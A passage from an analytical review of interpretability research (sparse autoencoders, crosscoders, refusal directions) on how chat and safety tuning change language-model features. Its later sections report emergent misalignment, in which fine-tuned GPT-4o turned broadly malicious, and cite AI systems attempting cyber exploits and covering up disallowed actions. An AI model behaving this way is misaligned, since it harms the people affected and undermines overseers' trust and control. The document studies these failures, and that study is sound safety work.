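A chat-only latent that passes every check may still not be new. Suppose the base model has a feature that marks the end of a joke, and tuning makes it also fire on the marker that opens the model's reply. A crosscoder latent has one activation for both models, so a single latent cannot be on in the chat model and off in the base model at that marker. The crosscoder needs a second latent, with a chat direction and no base direction. Latent scaling would pass the second latent because it checks the base model's activations only where that latent fires, and the base model does lack the feature there. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish new latents from existing ones that now activate in different contexts.

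The L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent with almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mostly in different contexts, so the two models seem to represent a concept identically but use it in different places. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had such a close match among the latents that the base model uses. This is only weak evidence against simple reuse, because 0.9 is a strict threshold. Even among the latents that BatchTopK classed as shared, only 61% had base and chat directions that similar. Tuning may slightly rotate a feature as well as change where it is used, in which case whether the feature is new depends partly on how "new" is defined.

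On the feature drift hypothesis, such changes of use are the main effect of tuning. To test it, Galichin and colleagues ran the base and chat versions of their six models on the same 10 million tokens of web text and kept the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13.0% of tokens in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late layers (medians across the models). On these tokens they computed two quantities. The explained ratio compares the base SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

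$$\text{ER} = \frac{\|\mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}} - \text{SAE}(\mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}})\|^2}{\|\mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}\|^2}.$$

It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio measures how far the same latents are active on the same token in both models:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|F^{\text{base}} \cap F^{\text{chat}}|}{|F^{\text{base}} \cup F^{\text{chat}}|},$$

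where $F^{\text{base}}$ and $F^{\text{chat}}$ are the sets of active latents. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Since these SAEs always have 100 latents active, between about 18 and 67 of the 100 were the same in both models.

These results rule out the idea that base SAEs transfer only because the two models' activations are nearly identical. They are weaker evidence for drift, because the choice of tokens nearly guarantees an explained ratio below 1. For two activations of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, and it grows as the similarity falls. An SAE whose squared error is a tenth of the activation's squared length would therefore have a ratio of at most 0.5 on every token with a similarity of 0.9 or less, whatever its latents meant.

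The intersection ratio needs a baseline. TopK keeps only the 100 strongest latents, so a modest change in an activation can replace many of the weaker ones. A suitable baseline would be the ratio for two activations from the same model that are as far apart as the base and tuned activations, such as those of one token in two contexts. If that ratio were also between 0.1 and 0.5, the figures for tuning would show only that distant activations use different latents. Galichin and colleagues do not report this baseline.

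New features would also lower the intersection ratio, because the base SAE would have to approximate them with latents that were previously inactive. Galichin and colleagues rule this out because their base SAEs reconstruct chat activations only 7–9% worse, but an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss many features, as the same researchers showed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Their tokens also came from web pages, where a feature specific to conversation would rarely be active.

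### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

The balance between new and reused features may depend on the tuning method. Supervised tuning trains a model to imitate example responses, while reinforcement learning rewards it for good responses of its own. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) applied each method separately to Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The supervised models imitated full solutions written by a larger model, and the reinforcement-learning models received a reward only for correct final answers. Crosscoders between each tuned model and its base showed that most latents were shared in every case, but supervised tuning produced many latents that belonged almost entirely to the tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced very few. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B.

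Shi and colleagues' absolute numbers are doubtful because they used an L1-type penalty and identified model-specific latents by the lengths of their directions, without latent scaling. Minder and colleagues had tried that approach on a Qwen model before and after further reinforcement learning. Their L1 crosscoder identified 59 latents as specific to the tuned model, but 58 were spurious, and a BatchTopK crosscoder identified none. For a version of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B with further medical training, 235 of the 246 latents identified by the L1 crosscoder were spurious, and BatchTopK again identified none.

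The contrast between the two methods could still hold despite this problem if artefacts were equally common in both, but they may not be. Supervised tuning used a learning rate fifty times higher ($5 \times 10^{-5}$ against $10^{-6}$), so it may have moved the model further from its base, which would probably produce more latents, both genuine and spurious. An experiment in which both methods moved the model the same distance would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the distance.

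Shi and colleagues also looked for signs that reinforcement learning strengthens what the base model already has. They took questions that only the tuned model had answered correctly and picked out latents that were more active on them after reinforcement learning (50 in Qwen3-4B, 16 in Qwen2.5-7B). On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question, amplifying these latents in the base models led to correct answers on 36% of such questions for Qwen3-4B and 12.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Random guessing would give 25%, and because the questions were selected so that the base model scores zero, almost any disturbance will raise its score. The gains on this test are therefore weak evidence that the base model already had the ability.

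Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how concentrated the changes are in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 worked mathematics problems and used one SAE to read its activations before and after. The 100 latents that changed most, about 0.35% of the SAE's 28,672, accounted for 25% of the total change, and the other 75% was spread over the remaining latents. Switching off the most-changed latents quickly reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics, whereas switching off random ones did not. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the result applies to further tuning of a chat model on a narrow task, not to the step from base to chat.

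This design cannot detect new features because it records every change as a change in existing latents. Zhang and colleagues assume that each latent keeps roughly its old meaning. They cite the Gemma Scope report for this, but its transfer test measured reconstruction, not meaning. Their best evidence that tuning reuses existing features comes from giving the untuned model worked solutions in its prompt, which changes no weights and so cannot create features. They again listed the 100 latents that changed most, and 57 of these were also among the 100 that changed most under tuning. Two random lists would share fewer than one latent on average, but that baseline is too low because latents that are strongly active on mathematical text are likely to appear on both lists.

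## Refusal and the depth of safety training

People who call safety training shallow may mean that it changes few of the model's features, that it changes behaviour at only a few token positions, or that later training easily undoes it. None of these implies the others. If tuning made one feature active on every token of a response, it would change few features but many positions. Later training might also undo a change to a thousand features more easily than a change to one.

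SAE transfer is evidence only about how many features changed. The test averages errors over all tokens, so it can't show where in a response the model changed. A change confined to a few positions, or to a rare feature, would barely affect the average. The test also uses fixed weights, so it can't show how more training would change them.

The number of changed features also does not show how much they matter. Refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests, best illustrates this.

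### Rebuilding the refusal direction

Galichin and colleagues build on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls refusal. This refusal direction is the average difference between the activations on harmful and on harmless requests:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[\mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\left[\mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}}\right],$$

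where $\mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}}$ is the activation at the last token before the response. Adding the direction to the activations makes the model refuse even harmless requests. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so one direction is a very small part of it.

The feature drift hypothesis holds that tuning mainly changes when existing features activate. If this is right, a base SAE should already contain the parts of this direction. Galichin and colleagues tested this at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, using their own base SAE with 65,536 latents. They ranked the latents by how much more active each was on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once in the chat model and once in the base model. For each ranking, they took the top latents and found the non-negative combination of their directions that came closest to $\mathbf{r}$.

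| Number of latents | Cosine with $\mathbf{r}$, latents chosen from base activations | Cosine with $\mathbf{r}$, latents chosen from chat activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only 5 of the top 64 latents were the same in both rankings. The researchers then added each reconstruction to the chat model's activations while it responded to harmless prompts. The model refused about half the time with the 64 latents chosen from chat activations, but less than 5% of the time with those chosen from base activations. The reverse intervention, which weakens refusal, also worked much better with the latents chosen from chat activations.

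These 64 latents make up about 0.1% of the dictionary of an SAE trained only on the base model, yet together they can turn an ordinary answer into a refusal. Safety training could therefore have a large effect on behaviour even if it changed very few features.

The contrast between the two sets of latents is weaker evidence for feature drift than it looks. One set had a built-in advantage because its latents were chosen using activations from the same model and position as the refusal direction. The base model also read the requests with a line break in place of the chat model's usual markers, which may explain some of the contrast. In addition, even if the two added vectors were equally long, the one with cosine 0.51 would push the activations 1.5 times as far along the refusal direction as the one with cosine 0.34. If the model starts to refuse only above some threshold, this difference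 could account for much of the gap in refusals.

Despite the small overlap, the other 59 latents may still have been active in the base model. A latent that ranked tenth in the chat model and seventieth in the base model would count as not shared.

### What a cosine of 0.51 leaves unexplained

When a combination of directions fits a target as closely as possible, its squared cosine with the target is the share of the target's squared length that it captures. A combination with a cosine of 0.51 therefore captures about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length, and one with a cosine of 0.34 captures about 12%. For comparison, the best combination of 64 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would capture about 3% on average, or less if the weights could not be negative.

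Some of the missing 74% may be unrelated to refusal, because the refusal direction contains every average difference between the two sets of requests, including differences in topic and wording. Another part may be spread thinly over many more latents, since requests about weapons and requests about fraud probably activate different ones.

The method also leaves out latents that are more active on harmless requests. These belong in the refusal direction with a negative sign, but Galichin and colleagues selected only latents that were more active on harmful requests and allowed only non-negative weights. In a similar experiment on a Qwen model, one of the three most important latents was active at the end of harmless instructions.

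The remainder may consist of base-model features that the SAE failed to learn, or of features that tuning created. Only features created by tuning would count against feature drift. Galichin and colleagues conclude that refusal comes from changes in how existing features activate, but a cosine of 0.51 doesn't rule out new features that also contribute to refusal.

Repeating the reconstruction with an SAE trained on the chat model could help narrow this down. If its best 64 latents also stopped near 0.5, the limit would probably come from using so few latents. If they reached 0.9, the base dictionary would be missing something important, though this might be due to the text the base SAE was trained on. Using the whole base dictionary would not distinguish between these explanations, because so many directions can approximate almost any vector.

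### The text an SAE is trained on

The base SAE in the refusal study was trained on web pages, which rarely contain harmful requests to an assistant. In November 2024, the group that ran the July 2024 transfer experiment tested how much this matters. They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of training text. One used the Pile and the other used conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, with both datasets put into the model's chat format.

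The SAE trained on the Pile did not sparsely reconstruct the refusal direction. It needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the SAE trained on chats. The chat SAE's latent was active mainly on the markers at the end of harmful requests. The closest match in the Pile SAE was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seems to represent harm in general. The researchers suggest that harmful requests are too rare in the Pile for an SAE of this size to learn a latent for them.

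The two SAEs differed much less on the usual measures. On real chats, the Pile SAE explained 75% of the variance and added 0.50 to the loss, compared with 81% and 0.39 for the SAE trained on chats. A reader would not guess from these figures alone that the Pile SAE lacked a clear latent for refusal.

The group trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen, one on each dataset, to separate the effect of the text from that of the model. The base-model SAE trained on chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model for reconstructing this direction.

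This is better evidence for reuse than the cosine of 0.51, because it suggests that the base model already represents much of the refusal direction when it reads a conversation. A base model could use such a feature even if it never refuses anything itself, because the conversations include refusals by other assistants and anticipating them improves its predictions. But the experiment covers one small model, with a single SAE for each combination of model and text.

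The same problem affects Gemma Scope's IT SAEs, whose training text contained no chats. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in prompts to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. They tested both methods on kinds of prompts absent from the training data, including new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and harmless requests that looked harmful.

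The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where the score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single SAE latent could separate harmful from harmless prompts even in the training examples. A classifier that used about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

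Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. On the unfamiliar prompts, probes on reconstructions from the original Gemma Scope SAEs scored 0.048 lower than a probe on the original activations, and probes on reconstructions from the fine-tuned SAEs scored 0.039 lower. So the SAEs were losing some of the relevant information, and fine-tuning on chat data recovered only a small part of it. The rest of the shortfall may arise because harmful intent is not a combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE would need many latents to detect it.

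Base SAEs were about as good a starting point for fine-tuning as IT SAEs, but neither kind was good enough for this task until it was fine-tuned on chats. The similar delta loss of the original base and IT SAEs is therefore weak evidence about whether either represents the concepts that matter most for safety.

### Persona latents

An SAE trained on pretraining text can still find safety-relevant structure. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used one to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model broadly malicious. For example, after OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad car maintenance advice, its suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank.

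The OpenAI team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They applied it to the finished chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their activation increased on 44 test prompts. From the top 1,000, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment when the team added the latent's direction to the activations or subtracted it.

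The strongest of the ten latents activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, and the team calls it the toxic persona latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o behave maliciously, and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour in the misaligned models. The change in its activation also perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models across the fine-tuning datasets the team examined. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm or satire.

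Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many personas during pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens the personas likely to give them. Because each persona affects a wide range of behaviour, the model then misbehaves on unrelated questions too. Their interventions support this account far more directly than a reconstruction score could.

Two differences may explain why this SAE succeeded where the Qwen one failed. This SAE had 64 times as many latents, and cruel or sarcastic characters are common in books and on the web, whereas harmful requests to an assistant are rare. No experiment has varied the two separately. The result also does not establish that tuning never creates new features, because the method searches only the dictionary it starts with. The tuning was a brief fine-tuning of an existing chat model, which is shorter and narrower than the training that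 turns a base model into a chat model. As the team notes, one would expect most representations to stay much the same after such fine-tuning.

### The first tokens and the chat markers

Safety training may also be shallow in that it mostly affects how a response begins. In their crosscoder study, Minder and colleagues inserted the base model's layer-13 activations into the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and measured how far its predictions moved. The divergence was more than three times as large over the second to tenth tokens of the response as over the whole response. They say this confirms a finding by Qi and colleagues (2024).

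These are averages per token, so the start of a response may not account for most of the total divergence. In a response of 300 tokens, nine tokens with three times the average divergence would contribute only 9% of the total. Part of the pattern could also arise because the chat model wrote all the responses. Once the opening has established whether a response is an answer or a refusal, even a base model can often predict how it will continue.

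Much of the difference between the base and chat models appears to lie at the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Of the latents that the BatchTopK crosscoder classed as chat-only, 40% were active mainly on these markers. Minder and colleagues also ran the chat model with its own activations at the markers and the base model's everywhere else. This brought its predictions at least as close to normal as adding the half of the 3,176 selected latents most specific to the chat model, but some of the difference between the models remained.

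Refusal fits this pattern, since the refusal direction comes from the last marker before the response. Smith and colleagues could detect harmful intent at the marker that ends the user's turn about as well as by searching the whole prompt. They suggest that the model gathers information about harm there. Ordinary web text contains no such markers, so a transfer test on it can't detect what tuning changed at the markers.

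### Later training

Measuring how easily later training undoes safety training requires experiments on behaviour. In the OpenAI study, fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it broadly misaligned. When fine-tuned on bad advice, GPT-4o became about as misaligned as a version without safety training, so the earlier safety training gave little protection. Safety training did help when the harmful training used reinforcement learning. In that case, the reasoning model o3-mini became less misaligned than a version without safety training.

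The misalignment was just as easy to remove. Fine-tuning the model trained on insecure code for 35 steps on secure code cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and 35 steps on correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. The health advice did less to stop the model from writing insecure code, so it seems to have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully reversing the original training. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

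More recent work at Anthropic suggests that how well alignment training generalizes depends on what it teaches. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training Claude models on cases resembling a test improved their test score but not their performance in separate audits, while training them to advise users on ethical dilemmas improved both. Gains from training on documents about Claude's intended character persisted through reinforcement learning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) still reports notable cases of unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports success in mitigating ten specific failures. The best fixes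 also worked on a held-out benchmark, in behavioural audits and on larger models.
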